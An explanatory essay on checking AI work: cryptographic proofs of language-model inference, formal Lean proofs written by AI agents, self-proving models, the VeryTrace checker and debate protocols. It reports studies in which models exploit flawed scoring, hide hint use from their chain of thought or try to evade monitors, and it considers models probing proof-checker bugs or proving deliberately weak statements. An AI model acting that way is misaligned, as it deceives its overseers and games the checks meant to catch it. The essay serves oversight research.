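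The verifier treats each pair of numbers as the values of a straight line at 0 and 1, so $h$ becomes $h(t) = 3 + t$. A layer's weights become a function of two variables, one for the row and one for the column.

1. The verifier picks a random point for the output, say 3. The claimed output lies on the line $10 + 6r$, which is 28 there. (The true line, $10 + 5r$, gives 25.)
2. At row 3, the second layer's weights lie on the line $8t - 1$. The claimed 28 should therefore be the sum of $(8t - 1)\,h(t)$ over $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. The verifier asks for this product as a polynomial. The true one is $8t^2 + 23t - 3$, which adds up to 25, so the prover sends something else, say $8t^2 + 32t - 6$, which adds up to 28.
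3. The verifier picks a random $t$, say 2. The prover's polynomial is 90 there and the weights give 15, so $h(2)$ would have to be 6. In truth it is 5. The verifier doesn't know that, but it now has a claim about the middle of the network instead of a claim about the output.
4. It treats this claim in the same way. At row 2, the first layer's weights lie on the line $4t - 1$. The true polynomial, $4t^2 + 3t - 1$, adds up to 5, so the prover sends $4t^2 + 4t - 1$, which adds up to 6. At $t = 3$ this gives 47. But the verifier has the input, whose line $1 + t$ is 4 at that point, and the weights give 11. The product is 44, and the verifier rejects.

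The verifier never worked out $h$. As before, the lie survives only if the verifier happens to pick a lucky point.

Longer lists need one variable for each binary digit of an entry's position. In Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32.5 billion weights, a typical sum has 5,120 products. Padded with zeros to 8,192, the sum takes 13 rounds to check. These same rounds cover every output of the layer for every token in the text.

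In the toy network, the verifier evaluated the weights itself. With billions of weights, the verifier would have to read all of them for every request, so proof systems use a commitment. The model's publisher releases a short fingerprint of the weights once, and the prover can later open it at a random point by proving the committed weights' value there. The prover commits to the values inside the network in the same way. As with ResCertify, the verifier never reads the record of the computation, so the third condition for iSMC's saving does not apply.

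### From a conversation to a file

Exchanging a million messages with a server after every chatbot reply would be impractical, so most proofs of inference replace the verifier's coin flips with a hash function, which scrambles any file into a short string that looks random. The prover computes each of the verifier's questions by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't tailor a message to the next question, because changing the message changes the question. The whole conversation becomes a file that anyone can check later.

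This makes the guarantee weaker than iSMC's, because convincing proofs of false claims now exist and security depends on nobody being able to find one. A dishonest prover can also make repeated attempts, since each small change to a message produces new questions and another chance of getting ones that let a false proof pass. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives an error of $2^{-103}$ per attempt, so a prover that makes $2^{60}$ attempts succeeds with probability at most about $2^{-43}$. That is secure enough against today's computers, assuming that no one, including an AI system acting as the prover, finds a weakness in the hash function.

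### Exponentials, square roots and rounding

A layer also contains functions that are not polynomials. Most systems handle each of these with a lookup table that lists every allowed input with its output. The prover then shows that each pair it used appears in the table.

One popular method, LogUp, turns this into a statement about fractions. Suppose the prover looked up the entries 3, 3 and 7. It commits to these values and to a count for each table entry, here two for the 3 and one for the 7. The verifier then checks at a random $Z$ that

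$$\frac{1}{Z-3} + \frac{1}{Z-3} + \frac{1}{Z-7} = \frac{2}{Z-3} + \frac{1}{Z-7}.$$

If the prover had used a 5 that is not in the table, the left side would contain $1/(Z-5)$ and nothing on the right could cancel it. For a table of pairs, the protocol first merges each pair into one number with a random multiplier. However, in a field with $p$ elements, $p$ copies of $1/(Z-5)$ add up to zero, so a cheater could use the missing 5 $p$ times without being caught. Sable, Solberg's proof system for language models, uses a field of about 2.1 billion elements, while a text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most $2^{30}$, which is fewer than $p$, and tests each chunk's values against its own counts.

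A range check verifies rounding. To show that 37 divided by 8 rounds to 5, the prover shows that $37 + 4 - 8 \cdot 5 = 1$ lies between 0 and 7. A claimed result of 4 would fail because it gives 9, which is outside that range.

Rounding is a harder problem. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which chips round after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. That order changes with the software and with how many requests the server handles at once. A tiny difference can change one token, and every token after that may change too, so there is no single right answer for a proof to certify.

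Solberg solves this by defining an integer version of the model in which every rounding has exactly one correct result. The provider then has to serve that version, which is slightly worse. On a standard text, its most likely next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions. It scores 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 88.0% instead of 88.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The tables do not seem to cause the gap. Computing the attention weights, one of the steps that use a table, in floating point did not close it at all, whereas giving the "queries" and "keys", which are intermediate values, 12 bits instead of 8 closed 37% of it. Wang (2026) also found in *NanoZK* that 16-bit tables for such functions hardly change a model's predictions, though Wang measured proofs of full layers only for very small networks.

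Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, instead applied GKR to a modified model that consists of a polynomial backbone and a separate table of correction values, which stand in for square roots and similar steps. Their protocol proves that the backbone ran correctly given the corrections, but not that the corrections are right. A wrong correction can change the output, just as a wrong weight can. The protocol also requires a trusted registrar for the model and a second computer that evaluates public data for the verifier and does not collude with the prover.

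### What a proof costs

The figures below are for complete proofs. Solberg compared Sable with zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, and with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The size of zkLLM's proof comes from a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
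| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | under 200 kB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB |

The systems in these rows ran on different hardware and prove different things, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of progress. Per weight and token, Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B are 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's, but Solberg used a newer GPU. Sable also doesn't hide the weights, while zkLLM and FlashProve do.

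Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to carry it out. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reported a factor of 70 to 95 for FlashProve. For iSMC the factor was only two, because its prover could reuse its solver's work. A language model's ordinary run leaves much less to reuse. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while a prover has to work in a finite field and commit to every intermediate value. For the long text in the table, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion values.

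Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That may be acceptable for an important decision, but hardly for every chatbot reply.

The verifier's side is less impressive than iSMC's. Sable's verifier needs 18.8 seconds on one processor core for the shorter text and 40.2 seconds for the longer one. It needs neither the weights nor a GPU. But Solberg's GPU carries out the shorter run itself in 1.86 seconds, which at the same prices costs about a tenth of a cent. A client with such a GPU and a copy of the model would do better to run it again. (Solberg expects that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds.)

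Such a client can always get a copy, because Sable suits only models with public weights. Each proof reveals a few random pieces of the encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs, anyone who collected them could reconstruct the entire model. FlashProve hides the weights, so it also works for models that customers cannot run themselves. By default, it checks only one token per request, the most likely next token, and doesn't check random sampling. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard.

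These differences show that a proof's protection depends on the exact statement proved. Sable's statement includes the rule for when a reply ends, since otherwise a server could cut an answer short and still prove every token in it. It also includes the random seed, which depends on a number the client supplies, so that the server can't keep resampling to get a particular reply. The client also has to convert the text into tokens itself and get the fingerprints of the weights and lookup tables from a source other than the server. A server that supplied the tables could put anything in them.

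### Cheaper checks that allow more cheating

Several groups avoid most of the work of proving a run by checking only a random part of it. Spot checks are likely to miss a single wrong step, as the example with 1,000 steps showed, so these schemes are meant to catch providers who cheat on a large part of the computation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that two models with clearly different outputs must also differ in many places inside. The server commits to the value of every neuron (one number in one layer). The client picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks for its value and the values that feed into it. Using the true model's weights, the client checks that those values produce the claimed one. It then moves to a random one of the feeding neurons and repeats the check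 until it reaches the input, so every path connects the claimed output to the true input. Checking single neurons picked at random from the whole network worked poorly, because the differences between models tended to show only in the late layers.

This reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check always detected the use of a clearly different model, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. But the formal guarantee covers only a server that substitutes another model with substantially different behaviour. For a server that runs the right model but tampers with it, the only evidence is experimental. Each path visits one neuron per layer, so the check would usually miss a change to a single value in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and the client would have to check thousands of paths to have a good chance of finding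 it. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the scheme for audits with many repeated queries and for providers who would face a penalty if caught.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples blocks of the computation and accepts small rounding differences, so the provider can keep its normal floating-point software. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sample finds a wrong block with probability 1/2 or more, and 105 samples all miss with probability at most $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that tries $2^{64}$ times then succeeds with probability about $2^{-41}$. But with the threshold set at half, a provider can falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 691 samples instead of 105 and makes proving take 6.6 times as much work.

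A threshold of one half is reasonable for a customer who worries about getting a cheaper model, since a cheaper model would make nearly every block wrong. But it may be too loose for someone who reads a model's output to find out whether the model is safe, because a single inserted "not" could mislead them. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against.

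Sampling can also be combined with exact proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves the computations of randomly selected layers. Its tests range from the small GPT-2 to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, and most of the timings come from single runs.

### A certified run is not a correct answer

Even the strictest of these proofs shows only that the committed model produced this output from this input and seed. A false answer passes if the model did produce it. A model with a hidden backdoor also passes, because the fingerprint identifies the model's weights but not how they behave. Song also excludes whether results from outside tools, such as web searches, are true. These results enter the computation as plain input.

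A proof still lets anyone who has tested a model for dangerous behaviour verify later that a provider is serving the same model. It can also cover the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. An overseer who reads that text then knows that the model wrote it and that the provider didn't edit it afterwards.

A proof that a network ran as claimed does not show that its chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. The answer can depend on the written reasoning, but it also depends directly on the prompt and the trained weights. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the model's actual process. Two 2023 papers, which Anthropic researchers summarised in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, found that models sometimes answer without relying on their written reasoning, depending on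 the task, and that larger models tended to do this more often than smaller ones.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In a second experiment, they trained a model on tasks whose scoring had an exploitable flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six task environments its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

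Both models are from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The hints were also easy to use, and a model can follow an easy hint without writing anything about it. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, repeated experiments of this kind with bad behaviour that required written reasoning. The models then had to expose what they were doing. So a chain of thought is better evidence about how a model did work that required written reasoning than about why it made a simple choice.

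A proof of inference would have certified every run in these experiments, including the misleading ones. It could be of some use in a faithfulness test, which compares runs, because a provider could prove what the model answers with and without the hint. This would show a client who can't run the model that the hint changed the answer, but someone would still have to suspect the hint and ask for the second run.

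None of this matters for iSMC, because its customer wants to know a fact about a chip. Any valid trace will establish that fact, even if the solver guessed the answer first and constructed the trace later. A mathematical proof is likewise just as good if its author copied it. That is why it can help to have an AI system write its reasoning as a formal proof that a program checks. But an overseer who wants to know whether a model is pursuing some aim of its own needs to know how the model reached its answer. If a model recommends a supplier because of a hint in its prompt and then writes a sound argument for the same supplier, the argument may be enough for the purchasing department, but it hides the hint's influence from the overseer.

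## Having the AI write reasoning that a program can check

Most steps in a language model's chain of thought lack the exact meaning that iSMC's verifier depends on. An overseer can instead let the model reach its conclusion by any method, but require it to then write an argument for that conclusion in a formal language, so that a small program can check every step.

When a program checks a model's reasoning, a wrong argument fails the check even if the model is trying to deceive the overseer. A more capable model can prove more, but the standard for a valid proof stays the same. The obstacle used to be that people had to translate each argument into the formal language by hand, which could take years. Language models now do this themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code in Lean, the formal language that many mathematicians use. Kevin Buzzard,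 a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses them in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. It expands each proof into one long expression, and a small component called the kernel checks that expression.

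The kernel treats a statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", you supply the function that takes a pair $(a, b)$ and returns $(b, a)$. The kernel works out that $b$ is a proof of B and $a$ is a proof of A, so the output is a proof of "B and A", as the statement requires. If the function returned $(a, b)$ instead, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

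The kernel contains no number theory and no methods for finding proofs. The rest of Lean, or whoever writes the proof, supplies these, and nobody has to trust them. In the terms of interactive proofs, the AI model is the prover and the kernel is the verifier. But the finished proof is a certificate, so the kernel checks it without querying the model. The kernel has to go through the whole proof, and the computation this takes grows with the proof's length.

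The kernel can still save an enormous amount of work, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. A mathematician's dead ends and abandoned ideas never appear in the certificate. (The kernel's own run consists of exactly defined steps, so in principle the methods of the earlier sections could prove to somebody with a laptop that the kernel accepted a very long proof.)

The check uses no randomness, so its guarantee has no error probability, but it does depend on the software being correct. As Xena mentions, Lean has already had one bug that made it unsound, and there may be more. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different bug, outside the kernel, that made a false proof look checked, although the problem was visible in the list of axioms behind the theorem. A powerful AI model might search for such bugs. The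 usual defence is to run a second kernel that other people wrote independently, since a false proof would then have to pass both.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite groups

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier work. Reviewers had found a serious gap in his first version, and he took a year to repair it.

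In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, mathematicians' shared Lean library. An earlier attempt had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful run used a platform that kept a graph of all the statements and showed which still needed proofs. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the run's six billion output tokens would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model.

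People contributed the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional remarks about priorities. The agents did everything else, and they made plenty of mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from their reasoning. Agents usually reviewed a statement before other agents tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a different false claim because it had cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation. Such errors could waste the agents' time, but they couldn't get into the finished theorem, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma.

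During the run, the platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. Afterwards the team built the whole proof as a single project. This build fails unless the final theorem rests on exactly the three axioms that Mathlib itself uses. An outside tool called comparator then confirmed that the theorem matches a statement in a separate reference file, and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, written in another programming language, also accepted the proof. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, or about 560 core-hours, which is a lot of computation for a verifier but little compared with what the agents used.

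Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the same theorem by a more modern route, compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web reports that he had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and that he then read the roughly 100 lines it found. They only defined a convenient shortcut. He also wrote that the result adds nothing to the mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof is correct.

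The second case did change the mathematics. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of its staff. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the errors found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. But in 34 places the Lean version had to depart notably from the published proof.

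The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification of finite simple groups depends. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) points out that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) therefore took a different route. Experts had relied on the flawed argument for decades, so this is good evidence that a kernel catches errors that human readers miss.

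Both projects started from proofs that people had already written, but formal checking also works for new results. After Claude found a new theorem while working on the Riemann zeta function, Claude and an Anthropic staff member produced a Lean proof of it, which also passed comparator. All these examples come from mathematics, though, where the concepts had exact definitions before any AI system worked on them.

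### Training a model to convince a fixed verifier

A model that gives correct answers may still be unable to prove them. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which learn to do both. Someone first chooses a verifier for the task, and the model must then convince it of each answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this check happens whenever somebody uses the model, not only during training.

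They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. As proof, it supplies the numbers $-1$ and $3$. The verifier makes two checks:

1. 6 divides both 84 and 30, so it is a common divisor.
2. $-1 \cdot 84 + 3 \cdot 30 = 6$. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it divides 6. No common divisor can be larger.

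A wrong answer from any prover always fails, however the prover was trained. If the model answers 12, the first check fails because 12 doesn't divide 30. If it answers 3, the second check fails because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6, and 3 isn't.

The simplest training method, transcript learning, has the model imitate proofs that the verifier accepted. This requires an honest prover to supply them. A second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, has the model write its own proofs and reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. It needs no examples, but the model must already succeed some of the time.

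A small language model was trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer. With imitation alone, it proved its answer for about 60% of pairs. Training with feedback from the verifier raised this to 78%. When the examples it imitated also showed the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, it reached 96%.

These success rates are averages over a particular range of inputs and could be much lower outside it, but the protection against wrong answers covers every input. A user of the best model would get no accepted answer in about 4% of cases, which is far better than unknowingly getting a false one.

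The hard part is finding a verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers. Any number theory textbook provides one for greatest common divisors. Lean's kernel can check proofs of any claim that has a formal statement, but nobody knows how to write a verifier that decides whether a contract protects the client.

### Checking part of an ordinary argument

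VeryTrace is an attempt to get some of the benefit for arguments that nobody could put entirely into Lean. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a chain of thought into a small language of their own, and let a program check whatever parts it can. The process has five stages:

1. A model solves the problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. A second model reads only the problem, not the reasoning, and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints. Otherwise it might leave out a constraint that the solution violates.
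3. A third model translates the reasoning into steps. Each one computes something, states an assumption, makes a deduction or gives the conclusion, and names the earlier steps it uses.
4. The verifier checks the translated steps.
5. If it finds an error, it reports which step failed and why, and the first model tries again. The verifier examines at most five attempts.

Suppose Betty has 50 dollars and buys two tickets for 15 dollars each. The translation records the calculations $2 \cdot 15 = 30$ and $50 - 30 = 20$. If the model wrote that 25 dollars were left, ordinary code would recompute the result and report the error. Code also checks that no step relies on a later one, and that constraints such as "the balance stays above 10" hold throughout. No formula covers a step like "Betty is disappointed, so she will ask for a refund", so a language model has to judge whether it follows from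 the premises. The language model also judges the assumptions, any constraint without a formula, and whether the final conclusion follows.

The table gives results for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that also did the translating and judging. Chain-of-Verification is an earlier method in which a model writes questions to check its own draft. The last column shows how often code, rather than a language model, checked the computing steps.

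| Task | Model alone | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace | Checked by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 competition maths problems | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| 300 robot planning problems | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% | 62–71% |
| Family relationships in short stories | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 2.8% |

The gain in maths is two problems out of 30, so it could be chance. The gain in planning is large, but the model alone got only one attempt, while VeryTrace could let it try again. Zhong and colleagues ran a better test of the mechanical checks by replacing them with a language model's judgement. This version solved 87% of the planning problems on average, compared with 90% for the full system in the same test, so most of the improvement seems to come from the structured format and the repeated attempts. The mechanical checks mattered more on larger planning problems, where they raised success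 from 77% to 82%.

On a separate set of school maths solutions, the verifier accepted 9.7% of the wrong ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. These rates are averages over ordinary mistakes, and they could be higher for a model that tries to deceive the verifier. If each wrong solution had an independent 9.7% chance of passing, a model that submitted five would get at least one accepted about 40% of the time.

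The translation is another weak point. The second model reads the problem without seeing the solution, but the third is instructed to add any assumption that appears only in the solution. The judging model then checks whether the assumption is consistent with the problem, which is a much weaker test than whether the problem justifies it. A solution could therefore rely on a convenient assumption that isn't in the problem and still pass.

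In another test, a language model rated the translations' faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 7.72 when VeryTrace's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. With so small a difference, the ratings would be of little use for finding bad translations.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel avoids the fallible judgements in VeryTrace, but it can't tell whether a formal statement says what somebody meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its customers can never overdraw their accounts. An AI model returns this theorem, with a proof:

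`theorem no_overdraft (balance withdrawal : ℕ) : 0 ≤ balance - withdrawal`

The theorem appears to mean that the balance after a withdrawal is never below zero. The kernel accepts its one-line proof, which needs no extra axioms, and a second kernel would accept it too. But the theorem uses the natural numbers (ℕ), which have no negatives, and Lean defines subtraction on them so that any result below zero becomes zero. For example, $50 - 80$ is 0. The theorem therefore holds for every balance and every withdrawal, whatever the bank's software does, and the software may well let a customer with 50 dollars take out 80. With ordinary integers, where $50 - 80 = -30$, the same statement would be false.

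Rute (2025) warns of a cruder problem, in which a few inconsistent variables placed before a theorem can make a worthless proof look convincing. For instance, any statement is true of a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. Rute says such cases have been rare so far. They could become more common if developers reward models for every statement they prove, because a statement that is subtly too weak is easier to prove than the right one.

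The standard reply is that people need to read only the final statement, since the kernel checks the proof. This works very well for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement is one line long and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can ignore the other 13 million lines. The classification of finite simple groups (CFSG) is harder to state because it requires defining 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) was a project to write just the statement in Lean.

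Readers also have to read a theorem's statement rather than rely on its name. The Fermat proof contains theorems named after Mazur and Ribet, but they cover only the special cases that the argument needs. Anthropic quotes a warning in the project's internal documentation against citing them as the general theorems. The bank's theorem has the same problem, and only someone who knows Lean's rule for subtraction would notice it.

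Back-translation is meant to help such readers. A second model, given only the formal statement, translates it into plain language, and the person compares the translation with what they meant. A careful back-translation of the bank's theorem would read, "If you subtract a withdrawal from a balance, and count any negative result as zero, the result is at least zero." The bank would spot the mistake. A smoother version, "The balance after a withdrawal is never negative", would repeat the original request and hide the mistake. So the method works only if the second model spells out conventions such as counting negative results as zero.

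Several people or models can also formalize the same request independently. If one uses natural numbers for the bank's balance and another uses integers, one statement is provable and the other is false, which shows that something is wrong. If two versions look different but mean the same thing, Lean can check a proof that they are equivalent. According to a project page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, comparator confirmed that a proof from an unrelated project established exactly the version of a famous theorem, about groups with an odd number of elements, that a benchmark had posed in its own wording. Language models are harder to make independent, because they have learned from much the same text and may misread a request in the same way.

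These checks take effort, and people sometimes skip them. Xena advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's collection of papers.

Many of the questions people want AI systems to answer have no formal statement to test. The lawyer who grades a draft contract has to decide whether a notice period is reasonable and whether a court is likely to uphold a clause. A model could turn such judgements into axioms, such as "30 days is a reasonable notice period", and prove that the contract is sound if they all hold. The kernel would then check the logic, and the lawyer would check only the axioms. But an axiom can assume any part of the argument, or all of it. Van Doorn, who wanted to state theorems without proving them, used an axiom that makes every statement provable. Rute thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice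 as hard to trust, and a long contract might need hundreds of them.

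## The case for two competing models

A formal proof about a contract leaves the lawyer with a long list of axioms to judge and no hint about which might be wrong. In a debate, a second AI model searches for a flaw in the first model's argument, and the lawyer judges only the point on which the two models end up disagreeing.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having them debate each other. Two models receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, the first model answers Alaska and the second Bali. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two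 weeks. If the first model has no answer to that, Bali wins, and the person has only had to think about passports, not beaches or the weather.

Debate works only if both models use their best arguments. A model with a better objection to its opponent's answer would then have raised it, so one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about the lines they left out. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't judge a champion's moves but can count the score at the end.

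### Why a single prover gets stuck on human judgement

Supporters of debate have a mathematical reason for wanting a second model. Suppose a contract has four clauses, and a prover claims that a lawyer would approve all of them, when the lawyer would approve only three. Each clause can be labelled with two binary digits, $x$ and $y$. Let $h(x, y)$ be 1 if the lawyer would approve the clause and 0 if not. The prover is then claiming that $h$ sums to 4 over the four points, and the sumcheck protocol seems suited to checking such a claim.

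As usual, the verifier asks for a polynomial in $x$, picks a random value such as $x = 4$, asks for a polynomial in $y$, and picks $y = 9$. The prover has now committed to a value for $h(4, 9)$, which the verifier must check. With a logical formula, the verifier would put 4 and 9 into the formula's polynomial. But no clause is numbered (4, 9), so the verifier has nothing to show the lawyer.

Only one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable matches the lawyer's verdicts on the four real clauses. Its value at this point is

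$$h(4,9) = 24\,h(0,0) - 27\,h(0,1) - 32\,h(1,0) + 36\,h(1,1).$$

To compute this, the verifier has to ask about all four clauses, after which it no longer needs the prover. With 20 binary digits instead of two, a single evaluation takes about a million judgements. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE still holds if somebody supplies the oracle's polynomial along with the oracle, but nobody can supply that polynomial when the oracle is a person.

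A cleverer protocol can't solve the problem in general. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false once computations can query a black-box oracle. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition that if a result depends on all of the oracle's answers, a prover can falsify any one of them, so the verifier has to check them all.

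A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for any oracle that all the parties can query. Chen and colleagues quote a rule from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The team calls this a heuristic, and it applies when the verifier is something like a person. Other techniques work when a task has an exactly defined verifier, such as the one for greatest common divisors. Relativizing is also only a minimum requirement, because a single oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the models.

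### What the second model adds

Debate relativizes, meaning that it still works when the computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgment. An example is the claim that some draft of a contract is so good that a lawyer would approve it whatever objection anyone raised. One model picks a draft, the other picks an objection, and the lawyer rules on that pair. If such a draft exists, the first model can win by choosing it. If not, the second model can find a successful objection to any draft. There may be billions of possible pairs, but the lawyer reads only one, and it consists of a real draft and a real objection rather than algebraic values that correspond to no actual text.

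Longer debates work in the same way. Every problem in PSPACE can take the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $y_1$ there is an $x_2$ …", followed by a condition that is quick to check. One model chooses the $x$'s, the other chooses the $y$'s, and the verifier checks the condition for those values. The condition may include questions to a person, since the models choose only ordinary values. So DEBATE, the class of problems that a fast verifier can decide by judging two competing provers, equals PSPACE, and this stays true with any oracle.

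A single prover can reach the same class without an oracle by using the sumcheck protocol, in which the verifier catches lies by checking a polynomial at random points. Debate relies on the opponent to expose lies instead, which lets it handle human judgement but weakens the guarantee. A debate is sound only if the model arguing for the truth plays well, whereas an interactive proof is sound whatever the prover does.

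In the original version of debate, playing well could take unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a later paper, calls the assumption that debaters have such power too strong. Irving and colleagues themselves described their complexity results as analogies and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Halving a computation of a million steps

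Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest model needs little more computation than the task itself requires. Their simplest protocol checks an execution trace by repeatedly cutting it in half.

Suppose an AI model has gone through $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 customer complaints and counted those that a reasonable person would call justified. Each complaint is one step, and the state of the computation after each step is the position in the pile and the count so far. The model that defends the result, the proposer, claims a total of 300,001. The true total is 300,000, because the proposer's total includes complaint 700,000, which was not justified. The other model, the critic, has done the count itself.

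1. The proposer states the count after the first 524,288 complaints. It gives the correct number, 150,100, so the critic disputes the second half.
2. The proposer states the count after 786,432 complaints, the middle of what remains. It says 225,051, which is one too many. The critic disputes the part before that point.
3. They continue in this way. The disputed part shrinks to 131,072 complaints, then 65,536, and after 20 halvings there is one complaint left.
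4. The proposer has now committed itself to the claim that complaint 700,000 raised the count by one. A person reads the complaint and finds it unjustified, so the proposer loses.

The critic always keeps a stretch with a correct start and a false end, so it disputes the second half if the proposer's middle count is correct and the first half if it is false. When only one step remains, that step leads from a correct count to a false one, so it must be wrong. An honest proposer is also safe from a dishonest critic, because whichever half the critic disputes has correct counts at both ends, and the person will confirm the last step.

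Spot checks would almost certainly miss such an error, and a single prover couldn't help much either, because the exact total depends on every complaint.

The theorem covers any computation that takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory. The honest model does $O(T \log T)$ work, while the verifier does $O(S \log T)$ work and needs only a constant number of human judgements. The factor $\log T$ in the honest model's work comes from keeping track of the position in memory. For $T = 2^{20}$, $\log T$ is 20, so the honest model needs about 21 million elementary operations, up to a constant factor. The verifier reads about 20 intermediate states and checks one step, which takes at most one human judgement. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round and no human judgements.

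The guarantee holds even if the dishonest model has unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues had already used halving in 2018, for example to count the primes below an enormous number, but their debaters might have needed to do an exponential amount of work.

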